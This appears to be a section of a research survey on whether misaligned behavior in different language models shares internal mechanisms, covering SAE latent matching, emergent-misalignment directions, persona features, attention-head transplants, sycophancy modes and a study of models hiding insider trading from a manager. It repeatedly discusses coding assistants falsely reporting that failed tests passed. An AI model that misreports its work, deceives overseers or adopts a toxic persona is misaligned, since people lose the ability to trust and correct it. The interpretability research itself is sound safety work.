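Later work suggests that SAEs do recover something that different models share. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, trained SAEs on representations from many image and text models, then compared the models using both the original dense activations and the strengths of the SAE latents. The latents often matched better between image and text models than the dense activations did.

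Bangachev and colleagues explain this with a model of what a representation contains:

f(X) = A(Z ⊙ M) + η

Z is a list of zeros and ones showing which attributes an input X has, such as "dog" or "outdoors", and it is the same for every model. M lists the strength a particular model gives each attribute, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. A holds the model's directions for the attributes, and η is noise from limited training data.

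Suppose two photographs each have ten attributes, three of them shared, and every attribute has a strength of 1/√10. The three shared attributes contribute 3 × 1/10 = 0.3 to the dot product of the photographs' representations. But the directions in A overlap slightly. If every pair of different directions has a dot product of 0.05, the other 97 combinations of attributes add 97 × 1/10 × 0.05, or nearly 0.5. Such overlaps can hide the similarity that comes from shared features, as in Liu and colleagues' work on superposition. Comparing the latents' strengths removes the effect of the overlaps, provided the SAE has found the right attributes.

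The model would also explain why neighbor overlap gives better results than CKA. Inputs that share many attributes stay neighbors in any model with little noise and little overlap, but the distances between inputs can vary because M can differ between models.

The sparse versions often agreed better, but not always. A simpler step, subtracting the average activation and scaling every input's activations to the same length, improved agreement consistently. The similarity measures use only the relations between inputs, so the comparison didn't require any latents to match. It is evidence that models group inputs by similar attributes, but it doesn't establish that one latent in the first model corresponds to one latent in the second, because the second model might spread the same attribute over several latents.

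### How well SAEs match within a single model

A match rate between two models is hard to interpret without the match rate between two SAEs trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data with different random starting values. They matched latents one to one, choosing the pairing with the best overall agreement in direction. In Llama-3-8B, only about 30 percent of the latents were shared between runs, according to Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A second SAE trained on assistant A might therefore lack most of the latents in the first. If 25 percent of A's latents had a match in assistant B, that would be close to the most the method could find.

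The baseline varies with the SAEs and the matching rule. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on ten language models and counted a latent as shared if its direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with some direction in another run. Between 44 and 68 percent were shared under this more lenient rule, which allows several latents to have the same partner. Lan and colleagues' method gave an average SVCCA score of 0.376 for two SAEs trained on the same layers of Pythia-70m, and 0.94 for two trained on a one-layer model of children's stories. The Pythia score is lower than the 0.70 they found between two different Gemma models, so the quality of the SAEs can evidently matter more than whether they come from the same model.

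Rare latents seem to match worst. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) trained five SAEs for each combination of three small language models and two dictionary sizes. They ranked the latents by energy, a latent's average squared activation, which is low for latents that activate weakly or rarely. The highest-energy latents, which together held half of the energy, accounted for 16 to 29 percent of the mismatch between SAEs, while the lowest-energy latents, which held a tenth, accounted for 28 to 40 percent. A latent for an occasional misbehavior would probably be in the lowest-energy group.

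### Why the most important latents can fail to match

Delisle and Tan found that, in several models, the latents with the largest effect on the model's output were less likely to recur across SAE training runs than latents overall. They measured a latent's importance by how much worse the model predicted text after they set the latent to zero. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, only 5 to 11 percent of the 50 most important latents were shared between runs, compared with 47 to 63 percent of all latents.

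The cause is a small number of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few units at a few token positions. In the middle layers of the ten models, a single direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance. An SAE can reconstruct activity along this direction in many ways. For example, one latent with the direction (1, 0) and a strength of 10 exactly reconstructs the activity (10, 0). So do two latents with the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with a strength of 8.33, because their second components cancel. TopK SAEs, a common type, limit how many latents can be active but not how strong they are. Training therefore does not favor the single latent, and each run ends up with a different set of partly aligned latents.

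These latents look important because removing one upsets the cancellation. Without the second latent in the example, the reconstruction is (5, 6.67), with a large error in a direction that had no activity. Delisle and Tan confirmed that this accounts for most of the damage in real models. Removing only the part of each top latent outside the dominant direction still caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage in the four models they tested.

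They also found several remedies. Removing the dominant direction before training the SAE, and adding it back after the reconstruction, raised the share of recurring top latents to between 73 and 99.5 percent in the affected models. In GPT-2, a penalty on the latents' strengths raised this share from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. In the example, two latents have a total strength of 16.7, compared with 10 for a single latent, so the penalty favors the single latent. For an existing SAE, leaving the partly aligned latents out of the ranking was enough. The problem also affects shared dictionaries. In crosscoders trained on pairs of activation sets from Pythia-1.4B, only 3 to 4 percent of the top latents recurred between runs, and removing the dominant direction raised this to between 83 and 93 percent.

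A team that picked the most important latents in each assistant and found no matches could wrongly conclude that the assistants work differently. The two Gemma models that Delisle and Tan tested did not have this problem, because 87 and 92 percent of their top latents recurred without any correction.

Massive activations can also make an SAE's reconstruction look more complete than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but left 33 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The direction behind a rare false report could be in that unexplained 33 percent, and then the SAE would have no latent for it that could be matched with another model's.

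### Three ways for two latents to be the same

Suvorikova and colleagues distinguish three ways two latents can be similar: they can have similar directions, be active on the same inputs, or change the model's output in the same way when removed. They proved that latents with identical directions may never be active together, and that latents active on exactly the same inputs can have directions at right angles. In assistant A, for example, one SAE might have a single latent for false reports, while another has one for false reports about Python and one for false reports about JavaScript. The two specialized latents could have the same direction but would never be active together.

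If the later layers were linear, the third kind of similarity would have a simple formula:

similarity of effects = similarity of activity × cosine between the changes in output

The cosine can't exceed 1, so two latents that are rarely active together can't have similar effects overall. In real models the later layers are not linear, so the formula is only an approximation for small interventions.

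Splitting a feature also lowers activation similarity. If one latent corresponds to several that divide its inputs among them, its similarity to each is the square root of that latent's share of its energy. An even split into two gives 0.71, and an even split into four gives 0.5. A rule that requires a similarity of 0.7 would therefore accept the two-way split and reject the four-way split, even though the smaller latents together cover all the original latent's inputs in both cases.

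Suvorikova and colleagues therefore measure how much of one latent corresponds to another, rather than asking whether the two match. Their method treats each dictionary's energy as material and finds an efficient way to move it from one dictionary's latents to the other's, with a larger penalty for moves between dissimilar latents. In a small model trained on children's stories, two latents from different SAEs both responded most to "mom", "dad" and "my". The method assigned 98.75 percent of the first latent's energy to the second, but this made up only 55 percent of the second latent's energy, so the second was evidently broader. Calling the pair a match would hide this difference, and removing the second latent could change behavior unrelated to the first. The fractions describe only activity, and Suvorikova and colleagues say that they don't establish equal effects on the output.

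### Whether removing a matched latent has the same effect

Karl Li measured the effects directly. The experiments used the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP in three settings, which differed in the model, the layer or the size of the dictionary. For each setting, Li trained five SAEs on the same layer from different starting values and matched their latents by direction, as Paulo and Belrose had done. Li then removed a latent, recorded the change δ in the model's output over 500 images, and did the same for its match to get δ′. The pair passed if

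Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖² ≤ 0.25

A match that changes the output in the right direction but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25 and just passes.

| Setting | Matched pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Latents that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 latents | 304 (12 percent) | 50 (8 percent) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | 1,057 (41 percent) | 211 (33 percent) |
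| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | 1,790 (70 percent) | 368 (57 percent) |

When Li shuffled the matches, none of 4,608 pairs passed, and no latent passed when its match came from an SAE whose directions had stayed random, so the passes were not accidental. In the first setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both their decoder and encoder directions still failed. Replacing one latent from the first SAE with a combination of several from the second helped only a little, so feature splitting explains few of the failures.

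Li found a cheaper test that predicted almost all the outcomes without running the later layers. It compares what the two latents add to the layer itself. The error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the similarity of activity and r is the ratio of the latents' overall strengths. With r = 1 and both c and ρ at 0.9, the error is 0.38 and the test predicts a failure. At 0.95 the error is 0.195 and it predicts a pass. Even with the most favorable r, the product of c and ρ has to be at least 0.87. A cosine of 0.7, the threshold in Delisle and Tan's study, is therefore far too low to expect the same effect. The cheaper test was wrong for 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, and for one pair the disagreement remained on new images. Its two latents added much the same thing to the layer (an error of 0.178) but had clearly different effects on the output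 (0.451).

Delisle and Tan have a more limited result for language models. They changed the strengths of five selected latents to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". After they excluded the latents affected by massive activations, the switch succeeded in 4 to 32 percent of cases in three of the models. Matched latents from SAEs trained from different starting values had success rates within half a percentage point of these. Similar average success rates are weaker evidence than Li's test, since the two sets of latents could succeed on different sentences.

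Each of these experiments compared SAEs trained on the same model. Two different models also differ in their later layers, so an even smaller share of matches could have equal effects. Li's less compute-intensive test doesn't apply directly to models with different coordinates, but comparing outputs could work for two language models with the same vocabulary.

### Good and bad latents in three medical models

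In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of latents across three models that write reports on chest X-rays: RadVLM, LLaVA-Rad and CheXOne. They removed latents one at a time while each model wrote reports on 100 X-rays, and an automatic grader counted four types of error: false findings, missed findings, wrong locations and wrong severity. They classified a latent as one to boost if removing it made errors more frequent, and as one to suppress if removing it made them less frequent.

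Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then tested whether the top 100 latents to boost and the top 100 to suppress affected the same types of error in different models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.65 to 0.75 for the latents to boost and 0.41 to 0.58 for those to suppress. They conclude that the models share the mechanisms behind good reports, but that each has its own mechanisms for hallucinations. If this held for misaligned behavior too, the two assistants would probably share mechanisms for writing code but differ in those that lead to false reports.

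The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The overlap compares profiles of four error types and doesn't match any latents, so two models could have the same profile through unrelated latents. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also say that the confidence intervals for latents to suppress and latents to boost never overlap, but for RadVLM and CheXOne they do (0.45 to 0.71 and 0.56 to 0.94, respectively). The intervals come from resampling only four layers.

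The classification may be unreliable. In one layer of RadVLM, 494 of the 500 latents increased false findings when removed one at a time, and it is unlikely that so many separately prevent false findings. All 500 tests used the same 100 original reports for comparison, so if those happened to contain unusually few false findings, almost any intervention would seem to add some. The adjustments improved the main quality score of all three models on new X-rays, but in RadVLM the total number of significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014 because the model invented more findings, though it missed fewer.

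### What a matched "deception" latent would mean

Suppose a team finds a latent labeled "deception" in assistant A, and its activations have a correlation of 0.8 with those of its best match in assistant B on a large sample of web text. The two latents are then active on much the same words. Those words probably come from texts about deception, such as a novel about a con man or a news report on fraud, and an honest assistant would probably have a similar latent. The match alone doesn't show that either latent is active when the assistant itself makes a false report, let alone that the latent causes the false report.

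If two models have matching "toxic persona" latents, like the persona latents that OpenAI researchers found in GPT-4o, this may mean only that both can represent an unpleasant character. The match would be more relevant to whether they misbehave the same way if harmful fine-tuning, but not harmless fine-tuning, made the latent more active in both models.

To test whether the matched latents cause the false reports, the team would still have to suppress each one in its own model, suppress other latents as a control, and count the false reports. Even if the reports stopped only when the team suppressed the matched latents, those latents could produce false reports in different ways. In A the latent might keep the model from attending to the error message, while in B it might change only the wording of the final summary. Making the error message more prominent would then work for A but not for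 B.

A missing match would be even harder to interpret. B's SAE might have split the feature among several latents, absorbed it into a broader one or failed to find it. Training more SAEs on B would help only somewhat, because a feature that one SAE misses is likely to be missing from the next one as well. In Karl Li's third setting, 70 percent of matched pairs passed. If the failures had been independent, only about 24 percent of latents would have passed in all four other SAEs, but 57 percent did, so the failures were concentrated in the same latents.

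## Misaligned models fine-tuned from the same base

Two fine-tunes of one base model are the easiest misaligned models to compare. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and usually changes them only slightly. Many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a layer's original weights W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. Because the changes are usually small, each unit keeps roughly the same role in every fine-tune, and researchers can compare directions from two fine-tunes by their cosine without first fitting a rotation. Attention heads also keep their positions, and a single SAE can describe all the fine-tunes, so researchers don't have to match latents between SAEs.

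Most of these comparisons concern emergent misalignment, because researchers can produce it in one base model with very different datasets. They usually measure it with open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer typically counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

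### One direction for several kinds of bad advice

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets, mainly bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. They computed a difference-in-means direction for misalignment from each model's activations. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. In a layer of 5,120 units, the cosine between two unrelated directions is usually within 0.03 of zero.

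Soligo and colleagues also removed the direction found in one fine-tune from the activations of others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, cite this as evidence that a direction from one model can suppress misaligned behavior in another. This result is stronger evidence than the cosine similarities, because aligned and misaligned answers also differ in content and tone. Any model will have different average activations for the two sets of answers, and fine-tunes of one base will probably have similar differences whether or not those differences cause the misbehavior.

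Removing one model's misalignment direction from a second model may only partly suppress the second model's misalignment, even if the two models' directions have a high cosine similarity. Suppose the second model's misalignment depends on w, and the first model's direction v has a cosine of 0.8 with it. If both have length one, then w = 0.8v + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. Removing v leaves 0.6u, whose component along w is 0.36. The remaining 36 percent of the signal could still affect some answers.

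In August 2026, Li and colleagues showed that the agreement depends on the format of the training data. They fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models, Olmo-3.1 and Qwen2.5, on more varied datasets. One dataset contained unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and training on it also produces emergent misalignment. They rewrote some of the conversations as programming tasks with the same content. The table gives the average cosine over all layers.

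| Base model | First dataset | Second dataset | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice | Financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice | Insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice | Insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | The same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice | Aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

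Bad medical advice and odd musical tastes share little except the conversational format, but their directions are more similar than the directions for the same medical advice in two formats. The high cosines for medical, financial and sports advice may therefore be partly due to their shared format.

Li and colleagues then removed directions from the Olmo model fine-tuned on medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model instead raised the rate to 15.28 percent. The two directions have a cosine of −0.04, so removing the insecure-code direction should leave more than 99 percent of the medical direction's signal intact. The increase must come from something else that the removal disturbed. The comparison did not include a random direction of equal size, so it can't show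 whether the disturbance is specific to the insecure-code direction. It does show that removing a direction found in one misaligned fine-tune can fail to reduce misalignment in another fine-tune of the same base, or even increase it.

### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for features more specific than a single average direction. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code and on incorrect answers in areas such as health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They compared the fine-tuned models using one SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer as it processed pretraining text.

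1. For each latent, they measured how much its average activation on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning.
2. They ranked the latents by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept 1,000 candidates.
3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate, which means that they added a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations at every token. They adjusted the strength so that no more than 10 percent of the answers were incoherent.
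4. They selected the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment. Subtracting these latents' directions could also suppress misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

The most effective latent was a "toxic persona" latent, which was active in every emergently misaligned model examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned fine-tunes behave better. The increase in its activation also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones. A different kind of evidence for personas came from the reasoning model o3-mini, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning after reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers.

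Ranking latents by their average increase in activation across nine models favors latents that the models share. If a latent's activation rises sharply in only one model, its average rises by only a ninth as much, and it may drop out of the ranking. But Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant latents, so the averaging probably didn't create the agreement among the models.

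Fine-tuning also changes latents other than the toxic persona latent. OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the latents whose activation fell most after fine-tuning. Steering with several of these made misaligned models behave well again, although steering the original model in the opposite direction with many of them did little to make it misbehave. Two fine-tunes could therefore have the same increase in toxic persona activity but differ in how far their helpful assistant activity has fallen.

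In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in four open-weight models fine-tuned on harmful medical, legal and security advice. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good advice about the same subject, to exclude changes caused only by the subject. Features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became more active in all four models, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity became less active. Most of the 200 features with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment.

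Vetter and colleagues steered with about 30 hand-picked features per model, and a fifth of these features caused misalignment. In three of the models, they also tested 50 random features from the same lists of strongly changed features. The highest coherent misalignment rate averaged 2.22 to 4.63 percent for the hand-picked features and at most 0.20 percent for the random ones. This is good evidence that the effect is specific to certain features.

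Misalignment induced by steering with certain features is weaker evidence that fine-tuning uses those same features. In Gemma 2 9B, the three most effective features produced three kinds of misalignment: fantasies of being worshipped by the whole world, rigid rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization. A grader would count all three as misaligned. The features that most strongly induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 also failed to suppress it consistently across the medical, legal and security fine-tunes. Vetter and colleagues suggest that steering with a feature can produce misalignment through a different mechanism from the one fine-tuning strengthened.

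### The search for shared attention heads

Different components may combine to produce the same direction in different models. In October 2026, Haseeb and Tahir tested whether the same attention heads contribute to it in each model. They used LoRA to fine-tune three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. They fine-tuned a fourth copy on harmless medical advice as a control.

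Their data consisted of 69 prompts, each with an aligned and a misaligned response, both written by the medical fine-tune. They used 50 prompts to find the directions and heads, ten for intermediate checks and nine for the final tests. The search had four steps.

1. For each fine-tune, compute the difference-in-means direction between the misaligned and aligned responses. Haseeb and Tahir used the directions at layer 23 of the model's 36 layers, where fine-tuning had clearly moved the activations toward misalignment in all three models.
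2. Take one attention head in an earlier layer of the base model and replace its output with that of the same head in the fine-tune.
3. Measure how much this moves the base model's activations at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction.
4. Repeat this for all 368 heads in the earlier layers and keep the five with the largest effect.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three fine-tunes. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. All the selected heads were in layers 17 to 22, and three random sets of five from the 96 heads in those layers would share only about 0.01 heads on average. But some heads may strongly affect layer 23 after any fine-tuning of this base. Ranking the heads of the harmless medical fine-tune the same way would have tested this, but Haseeb and Tahir report no such ranking.

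They then generated 16 answers from each fine-tune to each of the nine test prompts, while replacing the outputs of its top five heads with the base model's. For comparison, they did the same with ten sets of five random heads from the same layers. In this test, an answer counted as misaligned only if its coherence score was at least 70.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
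| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads contribute to the behavior. Replacing them produced fewer misaligned answers than replacing any of the ten random sets, and didn't make the answers less coherent. The replacement removed about three quarters of the misalignment in the financial and sports models, but only about 40 percent in the medical model. For the medical model, the 95 percent interval for the difference from random heads runs from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points, so the effect specific to the selected heads could be small.

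These reductions come from replacing five heads in each model, two of which differ from model to model. They don't show how much misalignment the three shared heads cause by themselves. To test those three, Haseeb and Tahir transplanted their outputs from one fine-tune to another. They did not let the models write new answers. Instead, they gave them the fixed responses and computed S, the average log-probability per token of the misaligned response minus that of the aligned one. The share of the effect that a transplant recovers is

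recovery = (S with the donor's heads − S with the base's heads) / (S with its own heads − S with the base's heads)

For example, the financial model had an average S of 0.013 with its own three heads, −0.107 with the base's heads and −0.037 with the medical model's heads. The medical heads therefore recovered 0.070 of the 0.120 difference between the base's heads and the financial model's own, or 58 percent. Haseeb and Tahir calculated the ratio for each prompt before averaging and got 0.59, the lowest of the six averages. The highest was 1.19, for the sports model's heads in the medical model, where they had a larger effect than the medical model's own heads.

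The heads are thus partly interchangeable, but the individual ratios ranged from 0.02 to 2.73. The transplants lacked a control with heads from the harmless medical fine-tune, which would be useful because base heads count as zero by definition. If the harmless heads also recovered half of the effect, much of it would come from fine-tuning in general rather than from misalignment. A head's output also depends on the layers before it, so a successful transplant may carry over changes that fine-tuning made elsewhere.

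All these results come from only nine prompts and one training run per dataset. On a separate set of 168 prompts, the three models gave misaligned answers much less often, 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time. Even so, the study provides some evidence for the last of the five claims about misaligned models, that matching parts cause the behavior in the same way. Most other comparisons show only that the models have similar directions.

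### A persona that was already in the base

Fine-tunes may agree because each one strengthens something the base model already contains. Nadaf tested this on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (July 2026). Nadaf extracted a candidate subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) before any misaligned fine-tuning.

1. Generate a response under a neutral system prompt.
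2. Have the model read that response twice, first after a system prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and then after one that describes the same speaker as careful.
3. Subtract the activations. The words of the response are identical, so the difference reflects who the model has been told is speaking.
4. Repeat this for many responses in one subject area and keep the four main directions of the differences.

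This avoids the weakness of comparing aligned with misaligned answers, which differ in their content. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped by an average of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Nadaf then built a shared subspace from the four and checked that it didn't just reflect writing style. Its overlap with a similar subspace for style was 0.182.

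When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, which had received no harmful training, produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers, while adding a random vector of equal size produced none. The activations of three published fine-tunes, on medical, financial and sports advice, also shifted in nearly the same direction, with an agreement of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

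These results support the idea that fine-tuning uses an existing structure, but three problems remain. First, the intervention during training also prevented the model from learning the bad advice. On Nadaf's measure, its adherence to the training task fell from 0.902 to zero. The subspace may be necessary for portraying any reckless character, in which case removing it would stop the model from learning the advice as well as from generalizing it to other subjects. Second, the random subspace had the same number of dimensions but may have held much less of the model's activity, which would make removing it a milder intervention. Third, removing the persona subspace after fine-tuning rather than during it eliminated only 36 percent of the misalignment. The fine-tuned model may have other ways of producing the behavior, or removal at that stage may be less effective.

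If Nadaf is right, agreement between fine-tunes is mainly evidence about their common base. The three fine-tunes had different harmful training data but shared the same pretraining. They can all misbehave through the same heads and directions because these existed before the harmful training began, and a model from another company may represent reckless speakers differently. The persona explanation does allow for wider agreement, since people who write carelessly about one subject often do so about others, and any model trained on enough human writing might learn this. But Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruction-tuned model, so it may come from one company's later training rather than from text in general. Whether misalignment directions transfer between model families has to be tested separately.

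### How robust the phenomenon is

Comparing the causes of emergent misalignment makes sense only if the behavior is reasonably stable. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (July 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The first round of risky advice made the model misaligned, and about 40 safe examples reversed most of the misalignment. A second round of risky advice then had almost no effect.

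The immunity depended on answer length. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again in the second risky round. They also failed to reproduce an earlier finding that a sudden turn in the LoRA weights marks the start of misalignment. They saw a turn around step 200, but it didn't coincide with a change in behavior. Their results mainly cast doubt on claims about how emergent misalignment develops and how easily it can be reversed, though Rao and colleagues don't deny that it exists.

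Li and colleagues found that misalignment is also less general than the idea of an evil persona suggests. They measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt in the base model's activations, then fine-tuned the model. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. These correlations overstate how well distance predicts a single answer, because they were calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and come from the best-performing layer.

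Li and colleagues argue that this pattern contradicts the persona explanation, because base models instructed to act evil did not show it consistently. The average correlation for these models was −0.08, but individual values ranged from −0.66 for Olmo to 0.69 for Gemma. The two explanations are also compatible, because fine-tuning could strengthen an existing persona and make it most active on prompts that resemble the training data.

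The choice of test questions matters too. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues, who discovered emergent misalignment, found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions but only 6 percent on a broader set of 48. In Nadaf's own experiments, models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time. Models fine-tuned on the same code with an educational explanation, which were meant to be the harmless control, did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Vetter and colleagues, however, produced misalignment rates of 17 to 35 percent in all 12 combinations of four models and three subjects, while the corresponding harmless fine-tunes stayed below 0.5 percent. Emergent misalignment is real in some settings, but two fine-tunes with the same rate on eight questions may misbehave on different prompts outside that set.

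### Similar behavior with different causes

Even a single model can give similar answers while in different internal states. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divided it into agreeing out of warmth, to win approval and to avoid conflict. They used system prompts to produce each mode in Gemma-2-9B-it across 948 situations where someone puts social pressure on the model.

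A classifier that saw only the answers identified the condition 57.8 percent of the time. It recognized 72.0 percent of the approval-seeking answers, because they contained more flattery, but only 18.7 percent of the conflict-avoiding ones. Linear probes on the model's activations distinguished the modes perfectly from layer 14 on.

The probes could have separated the modes perfectly just by detecting which system prompt the model had received, because each mode had its own. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test without these prompts, using situations designed to encourage one mode or another. Probes still reached 96.7 percent, but they may have detected differences between the situations, such as whether the user was flattering or threatening.

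The study's interventions provide only limited evidence that the modes have different causes. Adding a mode's main directions to a neutral run reproduced most of the behavioral change for warmth and approval-seeking, but removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed the output by less than 7 percent. The modes also relied on largely the same attention heads. Of the 96 heads tested, 26 mattered more for warmth than for the other modes, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The study therefore provides stronger evidence of different representations behind similar answers than of different mechanisms.

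*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, to see whether apparent deception requires the mechanism that researchers usually propose for it. In one experiment, the models had to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When asked later what they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten options. Every run had exactly the same text up to the question, and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a secret choice of its own, even though an observer might conclude from the answers that the models were lying about one. When the prompt did specify a secret choice, the models almost always reported it.

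In another experiment, the models answered factual questions about an equipment log, with each answer sampled from the model's probabilities. In cases where the usual sampling settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, and some of them occurred when the model assigned the true answer a higher probability. Random sampling could likewise lead an assistant to report that a failed test had passed, even if it had no internal preference for the false report.

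Other results do suggest a mechanism related to deception. Shkolnikov gave the models the role of a stock trader that had used inside information, and varied whether the manager already knew about it. When the manager didn't know, the models' preference for hiding the information was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The effect depended heavily on the wording of the question. The differences were 59 and 25 points with positively worded questions, but only 8 points and 1 point with negatively worded ones.

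Profit, the motive the scenario seems to suggest, explained the behavior less well. An instruction to maximize returns made both models more inclined to hide the information, even when hiding it would cost them the profits. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because the models did poorly on checks of whether they had represented the payoffs correctly.

The team could adapt the test of the manager's knowledge to its two coding assistants. It would run the same failed software tests with users who have seen the error log and users who haven't, and measure how strongly each assistant prefers a false report before sampling. If only assistant A's preference is stronger when the user hasn't seen the log, the two assistants' false reports probably have different causes, even if they occur equally often and a similar direction is active in both.

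## Comparisons across model sizes and families

Fine-tunes of one base model share activation coordinates, but coding assistants from different companies do not. To test whether assistant A's direction for false reports has a counterpart in assistant B, researchers must first convert the direction into B's coordinates by fitting a map from A's activations to B's.

### How a map carries a direction

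1. Give both models the same prompts and record one layer's activations in each, usually at the last token. Two models may split a prompt into different tokens, but by the last one both have read all of it. The results are the matrices X and Y, with one row per prompt.
2. Center both matrices and look for a matrix W that makes XW as close as possible to Y. With fewer prompts than units, many matrices fit perfectly, so researchers add a penalty on large entries. This is ridge regression. It minimizes ‖Y − XW‖²_F + λ‖W‖²_F, and the solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY.
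3. Multiply a direction v from the first model by W. The result, vW, is the carried direction.
4. Add vW to the second model's activations, or subtract it, and observe the behavior.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that carrying a probe from one model to another takes a different formula from carrying a steering vector. In case A of the four-input example, the second unit is ten times smaller in Y than in X, so adding (1, 1) to X's activations corresponds to adding (1, 0.1) to Y's. But a probe that sums X's two units becomes (1, 10) in Y, because it must multiply the smaller unit by ten to get the same total. Both directions are (1, 1) in X, but they are 79 degrees apart in Y. In general, researchers carry a probe by fitting a second map from the target back to the source and multiplying the probe by that map's transpose.

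Sadeghi and Becker transferred probe directions and steering directions for truthfulness and sentiment between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than the probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance. If this pattern holds for misalignment, the team could detect false reports in B with a probe from A but fail to stop them with a steering direction from A.

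### Flexible and rigid maps

A ridge map can make a transfer succeed even when the two models share very little. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, warn that a flexible map can construct the target's own direction. Suppose that in the shared prompts, assistant B makes false reports mostly when there is a deadline and a long error log. Assistant A represents deadlines and log length in two perpendicular directions, and neither affects its honesty. Ridge regression can map both of A's directions to ones with a large component along B's direction for false reports, because both help predict B's activity along it. Steering B along either mapped direction would then make it give false reports more often, and the team might wrongly conclude that it had found A's mechanism for false reports in B.

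A Procrustes map has much less freedom because it can only rotate or reflect. It keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, so it can't map both the deadline and log-length directions to B's direction for false reports. It also can't enlarge a weak direction. For a rotation, the formulas for probes and steering directions give the same result.

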